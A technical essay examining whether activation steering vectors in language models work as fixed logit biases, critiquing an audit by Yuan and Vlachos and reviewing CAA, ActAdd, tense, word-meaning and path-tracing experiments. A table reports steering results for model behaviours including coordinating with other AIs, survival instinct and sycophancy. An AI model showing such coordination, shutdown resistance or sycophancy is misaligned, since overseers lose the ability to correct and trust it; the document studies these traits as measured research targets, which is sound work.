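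### Cross-Rule Transfer

Audits of edited models usually check for damage on unrelated tasks. That would miss a label bias, because a trivia question never calls for the answer "contradiction". Cross-Rule Transfer, the test that Yuan and Vlachos propose, uses questions that have the same two labels and that the model already answers well:

1. Test the unsteered model on every rule and keep the rules on which it scores at least 95%.
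2. Add the vector on all questions from those rules, without gating.
3. Measure how far accuracy falls, and count how many answers have changed to the target label.
4. If accuracy stays at 95% or above, classify the vector as a repair of the reasoning. If accuracy falls and most of the errors are the target label, classify it as a label bias.

On 500 questions from the two entailment templates, steering lowered accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%. All the errors were false contradictions, 2 before steering and 298 with it. A vector extracted by principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the activations vary most, lowered accuracy to 44.2%. Artificial templates do not explain the drop either, since a vector built from errors on MNLI, a standard collection of natural sentence pairs, lowered accuracy to 35.4% on relational questions that the model had been answering well.

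The vector clearly pushes the model toward "contradiction" where that answer is wrong, but the test doesn't show at what stage the push occurs. The same false contradictions would appear if the vector led the model to represent every pair of sentences as conflicting. That would change something like a belief, which the model would still have to convert into a word.

Passing the test also means less than step 4 assumes, because a fixed bias of the right size can pass. Suppose the log-odds of "entailment" over "contradiction" are 5 on questions where entailment is correct and 1 where contradiction is correct. The unsteered model always answers "entailment". A fixed bias of 3 toward "contradiction" changes the log-odds to 2 and −2, and every answer is right. A bias of 6 changes them to −1 and −5, and every answer is "contradiction". Step 4 would classify the first bias as a repair and the second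 as an override, although they differ only in size.

The choice of strength therefore matters a great deal. Yuan and Vlachos write that no strength restores the contradictions without ruining the entailments, but their own sweep of steering without gating seems to conflict with this. It covers the source questions and CLUTRR, a set of questions about family relationships:

| Strength | Source questions | CLUTRR |
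|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.6% | 50% |
| 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 and 2.0 | 68.3% | 50% |

Read literally, the sweep's accuracy column shows that a vector one sixth as strong as the audited one solved every question in both sets. An appendix describes the perfect scores as covering only contradiction questions. If so, the rows use different questions, because the unsteered model gets no contradiction questions right, yet the column starts at 69.6%, its accuracy on the full mixed set. It is also unclear why anyone would pick 1.5 if lower strengths did better. Yuan and Vlachos publish accuracy on the competent rules only at 1.5, so their numbers don't show that every strength fails. If the literal reading is right, the model could already tell the two kinds of question apart and merely favoured "entailment" too strongly, which a moderate static bias would also correct.

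### The comparison with a logit bias

The logit-bias arm of the audit adds a constant +3.0 or −3.0 to the logits of the label tokens. Yuan and Vlachos chose this size to match the shift that steering causes, which they estimated by multiplying the layer-13 activations by the unembedding. They did not fit the bias to the steered model's predictions.

With gating, the bias scored 100% on the source questions without side effects, just as steering had. Any intervention strong enough to force the label would do the same. They then ran both methods without gating on 100 questions each from CLUTRR, SpartQA (the positions of blocks) and ProntoQA (chains of rules). Steering and the bias had identical accuracy on all three, for Llama and for a second model, Qwen-3.5-9B-Instruct:

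| | CLUTRR | SpartQA | ProntoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, unsteered | 50% | 71% | 54% |
| Llama, steered or biased | 50% | 29% | 46% |
| Qwen, unsteered | 44% | 40% | 78% |
| Qwen, steered or biased | 56% | 60% | 22% |

For Llama, this agreement is weak evidence. The unsteered model always answered "entailment" and the steered model always answered "contradiction", so each score is the share of questions for which that answer is correct. Any method that always produced "contradiction" would also score 50%, 29% and 46%.

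According to the published counts for Qwen, steering turned every right answer wrong and every wrong answer right on all three tasks. But Yuan and Vlachos describe the unsteered answers on ProntoQA as a mixture of labels. Qwen's vector pushes toward "entailment", and a push in one direction can turn "contradiction" into "entailment" but not the reverse. Either the counts or the description is wrong, or steering did something a fixed bias can't do.

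The source questions without gating allow a more informative comparison, because only some of the answers changed. The bias and steering at a strength of 1.5 (in the sweep) both scored 68.3%, which always giving the same label would not produce. All of the bias's errors on the 16,384 questions were right answers that it turned into wrong ones, 5,196 in total. The matching scores would be good evidence that the two methods are equivalent if both had changed the same answers, but the paper doesn't compare them question by question on this set. It does report very high agreement between their outputs in pilot runs with random sampling (a kappa of at least 0.94, where 1 is perfect).

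The 68.3% is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the audit. If steering gets every contradiction right, this score implies about 55% on the entailment questions, well above the 40.4% in Cross-Rule Transfer. A stronger push toward "contradiction" should also turn more correct answers wrong, yet the score is the same at a strength of 2.0.

### Where the vector acts

A pilot test of token positions is more convincing than the matching scores. The model labelled every contradiction question correctly when Yuan and Vlachos steered only at the final label, and none correctly when they steered only while it wrote its reasoning. If the vector had improved the reasoning, steering during the reasoning should have improved the labels, so this result is strong evidence against a repair. It doesn't show that the vector acts by the direct path, because the layers above layer 13 still process it before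 the model outputs the label.

Yuan and Vlachos also read the steered answers and found that the models went straight to the label instead of reasoning first. Steering at every token may therefore have removed the reasoning as well as changed the label, and they don't report whether the logit bias did the same.

The early-layer control supports their conclusion less than they suggest. Steering at layer 2 raised accuracy from 63.4% to 78.9% with 3,465 side effects, which they describe as weak and unspecific compared with layer 13. But the clean result at layer 13 depended on gating, and the layer 2 run was presumably ungated, since gating would have prevented those side effects. Without gating, layer 13 reached only 68.3%, so the layer 2 vector may have done better, although the two runs started from different accuracies.

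In another control, they transferred the vector between models. They fitted a linear map from Llama's activations to Qwen's, using 1,000 texts that both models had processed, and applied it to Llama's vector. Qwen's accuracy rose from 6.2% to 96.6%, while a random map left it at 6.2%. Yuan and Vlachos conclude that the two models share a direction for the label. A shared direction for "these sentences conflict" might transfer just as well, so this control doesn't distinguish pushing the output toward a label from changing what the model represents. They also built a vector after shuffling the success and failure labels, and it too flipped every answer to "contradiction". They attribute this to the label direction surviving the shuffle.

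The paper's argument that steering reduces to a logit bias assumes that the vector aligns closely with the difference between the unembedding rows for the two labels. One of its tables describes this alignment as "high", but the paper gives no number and leaves the measurement to future work. Measuring the alignment would be a direct check and would take little compute. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) projects steering directions through the unembedding for a range of models, including Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and its primary experiments took about four hours on a single graphics card.

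DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen3-8B, one of the audited models, fits the label-bias account badly. Without steering, it hardly ever produced a readable label on the three further tasks, and steering raised its accuracy to between 94% and 100%. Yuan and Vlachos explain that the vector forces the model into the expected format, with a label that "happens to match the ground truth". But on CLUTRR the steered model used both labels and got all 100 questions right, which it couldn't have done by always giving the same label. The vector may have stopped the model from rambling and let it answer the questions itself. A static bias on formatting tokens might have done that too, but Yuan and Vlachos report no logit-bias run for this model.

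Yuan and Vlachos end with a checklist for anyone who believes that steering has repaired a skill:

1. Run Cross-Rule Transfer on tasks that the model already does well.
2. Report side effects both with and without gating.
3. Plot how often the model gives each label before and after steering.
4. Compare steering with a direct logit bias.
5. For models with public weights, report the cosine similarity between the vector and the label directions in the unembedding, layer by layer.

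Their results suggest that Cross-Rule Transfer should cover a range of strengths, and that the comparison with a logit bias should record which answers change as well as how many are correct.

### Other comparisons with a fixed bias

There appears to be no published reply to the audit, but other researchers have since compared steering with a logit bias on more models and tasks. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, distinguish a model's sensitivity (how well its answers track the evidence) from its criterion (how readily it says yes). For example, they ask a model whether using a humidifier is wise in a very dry room and in a dangerously wet one. A model that answers "No" both times may still give "Yes" a higher score for the dry room than for the wet one. Its sensitivity is then fine, and a fixed logit bias toward "Yes" could make both answers right.

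Dong and colleagues built steering vectors from models' own Yes and No answers and added them at 60% of the network's depth. They tested five models on five benchmarks, most of which tested when to act, for instance by calling a software tool. For each benchmark, they used 50 labelled examples to choose the direction and strength of steering, and chose a fixed bias on the answer token in the same way. The bias did at least as well as steering in 19 of the 20 model and benchmark combinations that had an answer token. Steering clearly improved accuracy in only 5 of all 25 combinations, so it was easy to match, but we would expect this result if steering mainly shifts the criterion by a fixed amount.

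In a second experiment, Dong and colleagues found a limit to the match. They trained copies of two models to imitate either the steered model or a model with a fixed bonus added to the logit of "Yes", sized to produce the same share of yes answers. On four yes-or-no benchmarks, the copies trained on the bonus shifted toward acting at least as far as those trained on steering. On two benchmarks where "Yes" is not a possible answer, the copies trained on steering shifted further in every training run, so steering had apparently affected more than the logit of one word. But the difference was modest, and for Qwen3-8B the bonus alone produced half to three quarters of the shift.

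Research on whether models can notice changes to their own activations uses control questions much like those in Cross-Rule Transfer. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) added a concept vector and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The vector raised "Yes" relative to "No", but it did the same for questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two increases correlated at $r = 0.999$. At layer 0 and the highest strength, they were 3.19 and 3.22 logits. A vector that passes through the entire network can therefore still amount to a nearly constant shift between two answer words, at least on average. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports the same kind of general push toward "Yes" in Llama-3.1-8B, but *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found no increase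 in affirmative answers to unrelated questions when the experimenters injected concepts into Anthropic's Opus 4.1.

*Trajectory-Guided Steering* (2026) tested a fixed logit bias on clinical document classification. Applying the same shift to every document spoiled more answers than it corrected, at every strength tested. The paper's proposed alternative also adjusts logits, but the adjustment depends on how the model's preference develops between early and late layers. The result therefore supports adapting a bias to its context, but it is not evidence about whether adding a vector works better.

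### How far this reaches

The confound in the audit can also affect CAA, which builds its vectors from answer letters. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, made CAA vectors from questions about social norms in which A always meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected". They then changed what the letters meant without changing the vectors. If A now means "expected", the vector for "expected" should favour A if it carries the meaning and C if it carries the letter. Under all five reassignments, the vectors followed the letters more than the meanings. In one, steering raised the log-probability margin for the old letters by 3.0 and lowered the margin for the intended meaning by 0.33.

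This preference for the old letters appeared mainly when Gao and colleagues steered at later layers. When they steered at middle layers on another dataset, about the morality of everyday actions, the meaning had the larger effect, but either the layer or the task could explain the difference. The vectors also worked with new symbols, favouring "Z" or "3" where they had favoured "C". A static bias on "C" alone couldn't do this, but one that also raised "Z" and "3" could.

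ActAdd differs much more from the audited case. Yuan and Vlachos added their vector late in the network at the position that predicts the label, whereas ActAdd's wedding vector enters much earlier and has no direct path to new words. The two contrast prompts used to make the wedding vector also contain no right and wrong answers whose labels could leak into it. The concept vectors injected at layer 0 show that an early vector can still act much like a fixed bias, but those experiments don't establish whether ActAdd's vectors do.

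Evidence also suggests that vectors from early and late layers can work differently. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) studies vectors that make a reasoning model go back and reconsider. A vector from layer 10 had this effect although its projection through the unembedding did not favour words like "wait". Vectors from later layers did favour such words, but steered less well.

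The idea behind Cross-Rule Transfer applies to ActAdd more readily than its results do. Both labels are usually plausible in a two-label task, so a strong bias soon causes visible errors. The shipping essays were a much easier test for the wedding vector. A harder test would use contexts where a wedding word is plausible but wrong, such as "The widow wore black to her husband's".

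## Behavioural tests that a fixed token bias should fail

The design of the questions in a two-choice test affects what the test can show about steering. If the score is the gap between the logits of the two answer letters, and "A" shows the behaviour in every question, a static bias on "A" gets a perfect score. A perfect score for steering would then not show that steering does more than a static bias.

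If each letter labels the answer that shows the behaviour in half of the questions, the gains and losses from any static bias cancel. A static bias must therefore fail this test, while a steering vector that represents the behaviour can pass it.

Free-text tests are not always harder for a fixed token bias to pass. In *Logit Reweighting for Topic-Focused Summarization*, Braun, Mucsányi and Bahrainian (2025) added a constant to the logits of topic words while Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B summarised news articles. They used 25 words per topic, in several forms and spellings. Positive constants raised all three topic scores and left two of the three quality measures stable. With constants above 10, the summaries consisted almost entirely of topic words.

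Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steered summaries from the same news collection with averaged activation differences like those of CAA. Topic scores again rose with steering strength, and very strong steering again produced repetitive strings of related words. Steering and the constant shift therefore look similar on this test, including in how they fail at high strength. The two papers share a lead author, but none of the steering paper's six research questions is about a logit bias.

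### From answer letters to open-ended answers

CAA takes its vectors at the answer letter, so they might contain little more than a preference for a letter. Panickssery and colleagues tested this indirectly by removing the letters. They built vectors for seven behaviours from 290 to 1,000 questions each, and held out 50 questions per behaviour. For the open-ended test, they mostly reused the held-out questions without the answer options, but wrote new ones for sycophancy. GPT-4 rated how strongly each answer showed the behaviour on a scale from 0 to 10.

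These are the results for Llama 2 7B Chat at layer 13, with the vector subtracted, absent and added:

| Behaviour | Probability of the matching letter | Open-ended rating |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 15%, 30%, 75% | 0.58, 0.26, 0.94 |
| Corrigibility | 20%, 64%, 91% | 2.30, 2.82, 4.70 |
| Hallucination | 39%, 81%, 90% | 2.60, 3.28, 3.84 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 40%, 75%, 73% | 0.20, 1.65, 4.38 |
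| Survival instinct | 27%, 34%, 62% | 4.28, 4.75, 5.66 |
| Sycophancy | 54%, 69%, 62% | 0.26, 0.58, 1.26 |
| Refusal | 42%, 74%, 89% | 4.60, 4.62, 4.62 |

(The rating instructions for survival instinct gave high scores to answers that accept being shut down, so the label is misleading.)

For five of the seven behaviours, the open-ended rating rises from left to right. A bias on "A" and "B" cannot explain this, because the open-ended answers don't contain option letters. In one example, the choice was between a cupcake now and a double portion in half an hour. The model chose the cupcake now when Panickssery and colleagues added the vector at twice the usual strength, and the double portion when they subtracted it. Raising the logit of "A" might start more sentences with the article "A", but it would not change which reward the model chooses.

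A bias on other words might have had the same effect. Raising "now" and lowering "later" would favour the immediate cupcake, and lowering "afraid" and "not" would make the model less likely to correct a false premise. A vector taken at a letter could plausibly promote such words. When Panickssery and colleagues supplied an answer letter and let the model continue, it typically went on to justify that answer, even one it would normally reject. The activations at the letter may therefore represent an attitude to the question, or just the vocabulary of the coming justification. Either could affect open-ended answers, and the experiments did not test a bias on such words.

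The letter scores also predict the open-ended ratings poorly, so a forced-choice test can miss a real effect or show a false one. The refusal vector raised the probability of the matching letter from 74% to 89% but left the open-ended rating at 4.62. The sycophancy vector lowered the letter score but more than doubled the rating. Adding the immediate-rewards vector hardly changed the letter score, yet produced the largest rise in the open-ended ratings.

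A general-knowledge test provides some evidence against a strong letter bias. Panickssery and colleagues gave the 13B model two-option questions with the letters in random order. A strong bias toward one letter would have brought the average probability of the correct answer close to 50%. When they added or subtracted the various vectors, it stayed between 57% and 65%, compared with 63% without steering.

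### Finetuning on the same letters

Panickssery and colleagues also finetuned the 7B model to predict the matching letter on the same questions. For five of the seven behaviours, this raised the open-ended rating more than adding the vector did. Corrigibility reached 6.49, compared with 4.70 for CAA, and survival instinct reached 8.86, compared with 5.66. Training a model to predict a single letter can evidently change much more than its choice of letter, so steering is not the only method whose effects transfer to open-ended text.

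Sycophancy was an exception, with a rating of 0.00 after finetuning. The paper attributes this to a failure to generalise from multiple-choice questions to open-ended ones. But the finetuned model chose the sycophantic letter on only 44% of held-out questions, so it had not learned even the multiple-choice task.

A post with an earlier version of this comparison started an argument online. In that version, the finetuned models learned the task, with over 95% accuracy on held-out questions. Claude 2 judged 8% of the untouched model's open-ended answers sycophantic. This rose to 12.5% with finetuning toward the sycophantic letter, 22% with the vector added, and 32.5% with both. The post concluded that steering beat finetuning and that combining them brought further benefit.

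Critics replied that the practical goal was to reduce sycophancy. Finetuning alone had brought the sycophancy rate down to 2%, and subtracting the vector as well left it at 2%. The defence was that a rate that low left no room for improvement, and that the comparison needed harder questions. One commenter also proposed a stronger form of finetuning, which would give more weight to answers to which the model initially assigned low probability.

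The post argued that once finetuning has made the right letter almost certain, the model learns nothing more from the data, whereas the activations for the two answers still differ. That is true, but they would differ even if only the letter separated them, so the difference doesn't show that the vector contains more than a letter. The 22% is better evidence that it does, because training the model to choose the right letter accurately had a smaller effect on open-ended answers. However, the 22% comes from a single behaviour and could still reflect a push toward words of agreement.

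### Answer position and token bias

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) ran the balanced test on 40 datasets with Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. They randomised which letter matched the behaviour, both when building the CAA vectors and when testing them. For each question, they measured the gap between the two letters' logits at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line, whose slope they call the steerability.

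On balanced questions, a fixed letter bias would make half of the slopes positive and the other half equally negative, with an average of zero. Some datasets came close to this pattern, with two clusters of slopes or with almost half of the questions moving in the wrong direction. The slopes for immediate rewards formed two clusters, even though that vector had worked very well on open-ended answers. But the slopes for corrigibility formed a single cluster around a high median, which a fixed bias cannot produce on balanced questions.

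In most datasets, steering probably both promotes the behaviour and pushes the model toward one letter, and the balanced design lets us separate the two effects. Suppose the average slope is 2.5 when "A" matches the behaviour and 0.5 when "B" does. The mean, 1.5, is the effect that follows the behaviour, and half the difference, 1.0, is the push toward "A". Tan and colleagues found differences in both directions, toward "B" for corrigibility and toward "A" for a dataset on self-awareness. In some datasets, the way the options were presented explained much of the variation between questions, while in others most of the variation remained unexplained. They point out that correcting for the model's initial preference for a letter would not help, because the slope measures how much steering changes that preference.

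They also found that steering often worked better when the matching option was "Yes" than when it was "No". They class this as a spurious factor, which is fair if the aim is to steer a persona, but it is also evidence that steering does more than add a fixed token bias. The model answers these questions with a letter, and "Yes" is sometimes option A and sometimes option B. A fixed bias on the output tokens cannot favour whichever letter stands next to "Yes", so the vector must have affected something the model used when it matched its answer to a letter.

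*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff et al., 2025) covers 36 of these datasets, using Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering moved the logit gap in the wrong direction for about a third of the questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. If the target answer is A as often as B, a pure letter bias would move the gap in the wrong direction for 50% of questions, so it could explain the worst datasets but not the best.

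They also built vectors from seven kinds of prompt. One kind put an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour before the question and supplied no answer letter, so the vector didn't include a contrast between "A" and "B". All seven kinds moved the average in the intended direction, and none clearly outperformed the others. CAA's average effect therefore doesn't depend on contrasting answer letters. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a longer account of this work, adds that even the usual CAA vector comes from a position where the model is about to write a closing bracket, whichever letter it has just read.

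Both accounts are attempts to explain unreliable steering by properties of the activations. Steering worked better when the activation differences for individual question pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the activations for the two answers were well separated along the steering vector. We can't tell from either finding whether a vector acts on the output or on earlier computation, since a consistent direction could do either.

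### Tense and aspect

Tense is a promising test because nearly every verb has its own past form, so no short list of words makes a text past tense. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B toward past, present or future tense. They also steered aspect, which distinguishes "she drives" from "she is driving" and "she has driven". They computed a direction for each category from labelled sentences and added it at the newest position at every generation step.

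The models had to write a random sentence, repeat a given sentence, or convert a sentence to another tense or aspect after seeing two examples. To score each output, the researchers fed it back into the unsteered model and used a trained classifier to identify the tense and aspect from the model's activations. They counted an output as a success only if it had a verb and was not too repetitive.

On random sentences, tense steering succeeded 94% of the time for Llama and 96% for Qwen, while aspect steering succeeded 66% and 51% of the time, respectively. The other two tasks were harder because the examples called for a different form. Success rates there ranged from 18% for aspect in both models to 73% for tense in Qwen. All these figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best layer and strength in a large search. Steering could also change the topic. When Llama was prompted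 for a sentence and steered toward the present tense, all three published outputs were self-introductions by a 25-year-old.

Klerings and colleagues do not appear to have tested a static logit bias, and a good one might change tense better than the large number of English verbs suggests. English marks tense largely with a few auxiliaries, and many of the steered random sentences contain "was" or "will". A bias over the whole vocabulary could also raise every past form at once. If the model is repeating "She accepts the offer", the context already makes some form of "accept" likely, so the bias only has to raise "accepted" above "accepts". Tense is therefore a much harder test for a bias on a short list of words than for one fitted over the whole vocabulary.

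A fitted bias should have more trouble where a past form would be wrong. English uses the base form in "Did she accept it?" and "She wanted to accept it", even though both sentences are about the past. A bias strong enough to override a sentence the model is copying might also produce "Did she accepted it?". One could test both methods on such sentences, at strengths that give them equal success on the repetition task.

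A small part of the tense study comes closer to ruling out a fixed bias. The researchers gave the model a prompt containing "It is snowing" and added the past-tense vector only at the prompt's verb tokens, not at the generated positions. The model repeated the sentence as "It was snowing". Steering only the last verb token, or only the end of the sentence, had no effect. A logit bias at the prompt positions would have done nothing, because the prompt already supplies the next words. This suggests that the model copied from an altered representation of the verb, but the case study had three examples per task.

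### Steering toward a word's meaning

In *AutoLexSteer*, Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) tried to steer models from one word to a related one, such as from "treasury" to "bank". They prompted the model to guess a word from clues, such as "money, finance, teller, account" for "bank" and "money, finance, bonds, reserve" for "treasury". The steering vector is the average difference in activations over about 130 such pairs.

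They tested 15 target words on sentence openings that suited the target, the related word, or neither. GPT-4o rated the continuations from 0 to 2 for fluency and for how clearly they had moved toward the target concept. The comparison method took the difference between the two words' input embeddings, scaled it to the same length and added it at the same layer. These are the averages for Llama-3.1-8B:

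| Opening suits | Steering vector | Embedding difference |
|---|---|---|
| the target word | 1.28 | 0.43 |
| the related word | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| neither word | 0.18 | 0.24 |

The openings that suit the related word are the most informative. The unsteered model continued "The government moved public reserves to the" with "treasury for safekeeping". It wrote "bank for safekeeping" with the steering vector and "bank of the river, away from the rising flood" with the embedding difference.

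Judging meaning mostly doesn't rule out a fixed logit bias here. If a bias had produced "bank" after that opening about public reserves, the unmodified model would presumably have continued with the financial sense on its own. A fixed bias on "bank" would also have little effect on an opening about a vaccine appointment, where the word is implausible. We would therefore expect a well-chosen fixed bias to produce the pattern in the table, with strong effects where the target fits and weak effects where it doesn't.

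A fixed token bias could also explain the finding on unseen words. Wang and colleagues averaged the vectors for five related words per target, then tested openings that suited a sixth. The score was 0.59, compared with 0.79 for the five words used. A bias that raises the logit of "bank" favours it over any competing word, including one that wasn't used to build the bias. Wang and colleagues do not appear to have tested a static logit bias, and the embedding difference is not a substitute because the later layers still process it.

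An ambiguous word would make a better test. After "They pulled the canoe up onto the", "bank" is plausible only as the side of a river. A logit bias on "bank" would raise the word's logit here as much as in a sentence about money. A steering vector for the financial meaning should raise it much less, or lead the model to write about a financial institution.

The same word game also produced vectors for refusing harmful requests and for honest disagreement. On harmful requests, the refusal vector raised the average rating from 0.46 to 1.66, and a CAA vector raised it to 1.36. On harmless requests, where refusing is a mistake, the word-game vector raised it from 0.08 to 0.28, and the CAA vector raised it to 0.58. The clue lists contain no refusals, and their answer is "refusal", a word that models don't usually start a refusal with. This is modest evidence that the vector encodes more than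 the puzzle's answer. A fitted bias on the usual opening words of a refusal would be the obvious comparison.

### Renaming, swapping and banning

Renaming the options after building the vector, for example from A and B to X and Y, would make these experiments more informative. If the effect disappears, the vector probably acted on the old letters. If it survives, a bias on those two tokens cannot explain it, but the vector may still push the model towards the first option rather than the second. The vectors of Gao and colleagues behaved similarly, pushing the model towards "Z" or "3" where they had pushed it towards "C".

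Swapping the answer options can reveal a fixed preference for a letter or position. Each question appears twice, once with the matching answer as option A and once as option B, and the experimenter applies the same vector both times. A fixed preference helps in one version and hurts equally in the other, whereas an effect on the behaviour itself helps in both. Swapping therefore separates the two effects within each question, while random assignment separates them only across the whole dataset. Like Cross-Rule Transfer, swapping includes cases in which the favoured answer is wrong.

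The swap should also include negative strengths. Final normalisation can shrink the original logits, and this alone makes an answer that the model would normally reject more likely. The matching answer then gains in both versions even if the vector has nothing to do with the behaviour. This shrinkage occurs whether we add or subtract the vector, as long as the vector is roughly at right angles to the residual stream. A real steering effect should change sign when the strength does, so it is worth measuring a slope across positive and negative strengths, as Tan and colleagues did.

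For open-ended text, an experimenter can ban the concept's own words. To test a wedding vector, the experimenter would set the logits of "wedding", "bride" and similar tokens, including word pieces such as " br", so low that the model never produces them. The ban should apply to both the steered and unsteered models. A bias confined to the banned words would then have no effect. If readers still recognise a wedding from the vows, the rings and the nervous father, steering has affected more than those words.

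A wider bias that also favours "vows" and "rings" could still explain that outcome. The next step is to fit a static bias to the steered model's predictions over the remaining tokens and generate text with it under the same ban. The fixed bias remains a sufficient explanation if readers recognise weddings equally often in both sets of texts, but not if they recognise them much more often in the steered texts.

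If the wedding theme disappears under the ban, the result is harder to interpret. Steering may have acted only on the banned words, or it may have needed one of them early on to establish the subject, since the first wedding word in a text makes later ones more likely. To distinguish these cases, the experimenter can supply an opening that already mentions a wedding and ban the words only after it. A related control tests a vector built from English prompts on French text. This also removes the original words, but the model can still name the concept in French.

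## Tracing the effect through the network

Experimenters who can edit a model's activations can test directly which components a steering vector acts through, instead of inferring this from the model's output. They steer the model, stop one component from responding to the vector, and measure how much of the steered behaviour remains.

Researchers can stop a component from responding to the steering vector in several ways. They can freeze the component by running the unsteered model on the same text, recording the values the component computes, and inserting them into the steered run. They can bypass it by adding the vector after the component instead of before it. They can also subtract the vector from only that component's input, leaving it in the residual stream for the other components.

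Path experiments prevent later components from reacting to the steering vector. If the behaviour remains, the vector works through the direct path, which is a static bias apart from the final normalisation. If the behaviour disappears, later components must contribute to it, but their contribution could still be nearly the same in every context. Path experiments are therefore a much stronger test of the direct path than of the fixed-bias hypothesis as a whole.

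### One opening word

At the last layer, the direct path is the only path. Sinii and colleagues, whose last-layer vector mostly promoted the word "To", used reinforcement learning to train a separate vector for each of the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. These are average accuracies on six mathematics benchmarks, with the model sampling its answers:

| What they trained | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.3% |
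| One vector at the last layer | 29.4% |
| One vector at the layer before it | 36.9% |
| One vector at layer 14 | 40.0% |
| Vectors at all layers together | 42.9% |
| All of the model's weights | 43.8% |

The last-layer vector gives about half the gain of training the whole model, so a near-static bias can evidently make a model look much better at mathematics.

Most of this improvement came from how the answers began. Sinii and colleagues added "To" to the end of each prompt and let the unmodified model continue. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about 75% of the vector's gain. "To" presumably starts a sentence such as "To solve this, we first...", after which the model works through the problem using abilities it already had. The remaining quarter may come from other words that the vector promotes, or from its effect on later tokens.

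The unmodified model scored 14.3% with sampling and 24.8% when it always took the most likely token (greedy decoding), so some of a vector's gain under sampling could come from making the model less erratic. That can't be the whole explanation, because the last-layer vector raised accuracy to 38.7% under greedy decoding. The "To" prefix again recovered about three quarters of the gain.

The result is weaker in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the last-layer vector raised accuracy only from 11.7% to 14.7%, compared with 26.4% for full training. The vector made "final" and "Step" more likely, but its cosine similarity with the closest unembedding row was only 0.12, compared with 0.37 for "To" in Qwen. Starting the answer with "Step" also raised accuracy, and by more than the vector did when the model always took the most likely token. Sinii and colleagues suggest that this is because the vector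 is still applied after the first token and disturbs the later ones. A bias applied only to the first token might therefore work better than steering in this model.

### One token can also carry an edit made further down

Most of a steering vector's effect can come through a changed word, even when many layers process the vector first. In *REACT*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model that writes out its thoughts before answering. They trained a direction that favours safe continuations and added it once, at layer 20, to the third token of the model's reasoning. On a set of harmful requests, the share of responses in which both the reasoning and the answer were safe rose from 29% to 82%.

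The edit changes both the activations at that position, which later positions can access through attention, and the token the model writes next. Either change could influence the rest of the text, so Zhang and colleagues tested them separately. Swapping in the new token without editing any activations produced about 98% of the net gain, while editing the activations but keeping the original next token produced almost none.

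The timing fits this explanation. The same direction at the same size worked much better on the second to sixth tokens of the reasoning than on the seventh to ninth. When Zhang and colleagues forced the reasoning to begin with a neutral phrase, the most effective position moved to the fourth token after the phrase. The edit seems to work best on the tokens that determine how the reasoning begins.

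The edit is still not a static bias, because a dozen layers process the vector before the model picks the next token, and they may turn it into different tokens after different prompts. But the experiment suggests that a single edit sometimes leaves no lasting change inside the model beyond the word it produces. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) found that brief steering at the start of an answer, sometimes at one token, often keeps much of the effect of steering throughout. The paper gives a persistent internal state and the generated words as possible explanations, but its experiments don't distinguish between them. In the case Zhang and colleagues tested, the lasting effect came from the generated words.

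ActAdd can't work this way at first, because the next token is already fixed at the positions it alters. When the next token was fixed in the reasoning model, editing the activations had almost no effect. But ActAdd's wedding vector put wedding words into over 90% of continuations, so the altered activations themselves must produce the first wedding words.

### The layer before the last

In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the vector at the second-to-last layer passes through one attention block and one MLP before the unembedding. It can affect only a few components, so Sinii and colleagues could test them separately.

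Bypassing both the attention block and the MLP lowered accuracy and left an effect on the output comparable to that of the last-layer vector. Bypassing only attention preserved more than half of the vector's gain, so the MLP makes an important contribution. Also adding the vector to the values of one attention head restored the rest of the gain. Adding it to the queries or keys of any single head made little difference.

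This head contributes very little that depends on the text, because a vector added to the values at every position passes through it almost as a constant. The head therefore just gives the MLP another fixed vector. If so, a single trained vector added directly after attention could do the same job. Sinii and colleagues trained one that reached 38.8%, at least as good as the original.

Only the MLP and the final normalisation can then make the effect depend on context. In the published examples, steering replaced "solution" with "calculations", which may have been to stop the model from concluding too early, and favoured new lines and comment markers in Python code. A static bias could do the same wherever these tokens are plausible, so the examples don't show whether the MLP's response varies with context.

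In Llama, bypassing attention preserved about 70% of the gain, and no single head accounted for the rest. A vector trained directly after attention again did about as well as the original (19.9% against 20.1%).

### What a shared average shift can and can't show

Most of the other vectors are added much earlier, so their routes would be much harder to trace. Sinii and colleagues instead compared the average changes that the vectors cause in the residual stream after the last layer. In Qwen, the averages for any two steering layers before the last had a cosine similarity of at least 0.75, but their similarity to the last-layer vector was only about 0.21.

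Average effects can't show that all the earlier vectors are indirect ways of applying one bias, because averaging removes the variation between contexts. Suppose one vector raises the logit of "calculations" by 2 halfway through a solution and by 0 at the end, and another raises it by 1 in both places. If the two places are equally common, both vectors raise the logit by 1 on average, but only the second acts as a static bias.

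Sinii and colleagues also measured how similar the change at each token was to the average change. From these figures we can estimate how much of the change a constant vector could reproduce. If the changes all have the same length, and their cosine similarity with the average is close to $c$ everywhere, the constant part makes up $c^2$ of their squared length:

| Steering layer in Qwen | Similarity to the average change | Constant part |
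|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 | 32% |
| 14 | 0.71 | 50% |
| 26 | 0.92 | 85% |

The later the vector enters, the more its effect on the final stream resembles a constant. These percentages are only a rough guide to the effect on predictions, because the unembedding can amplify some parts of the change and shrink others to almost nothing.

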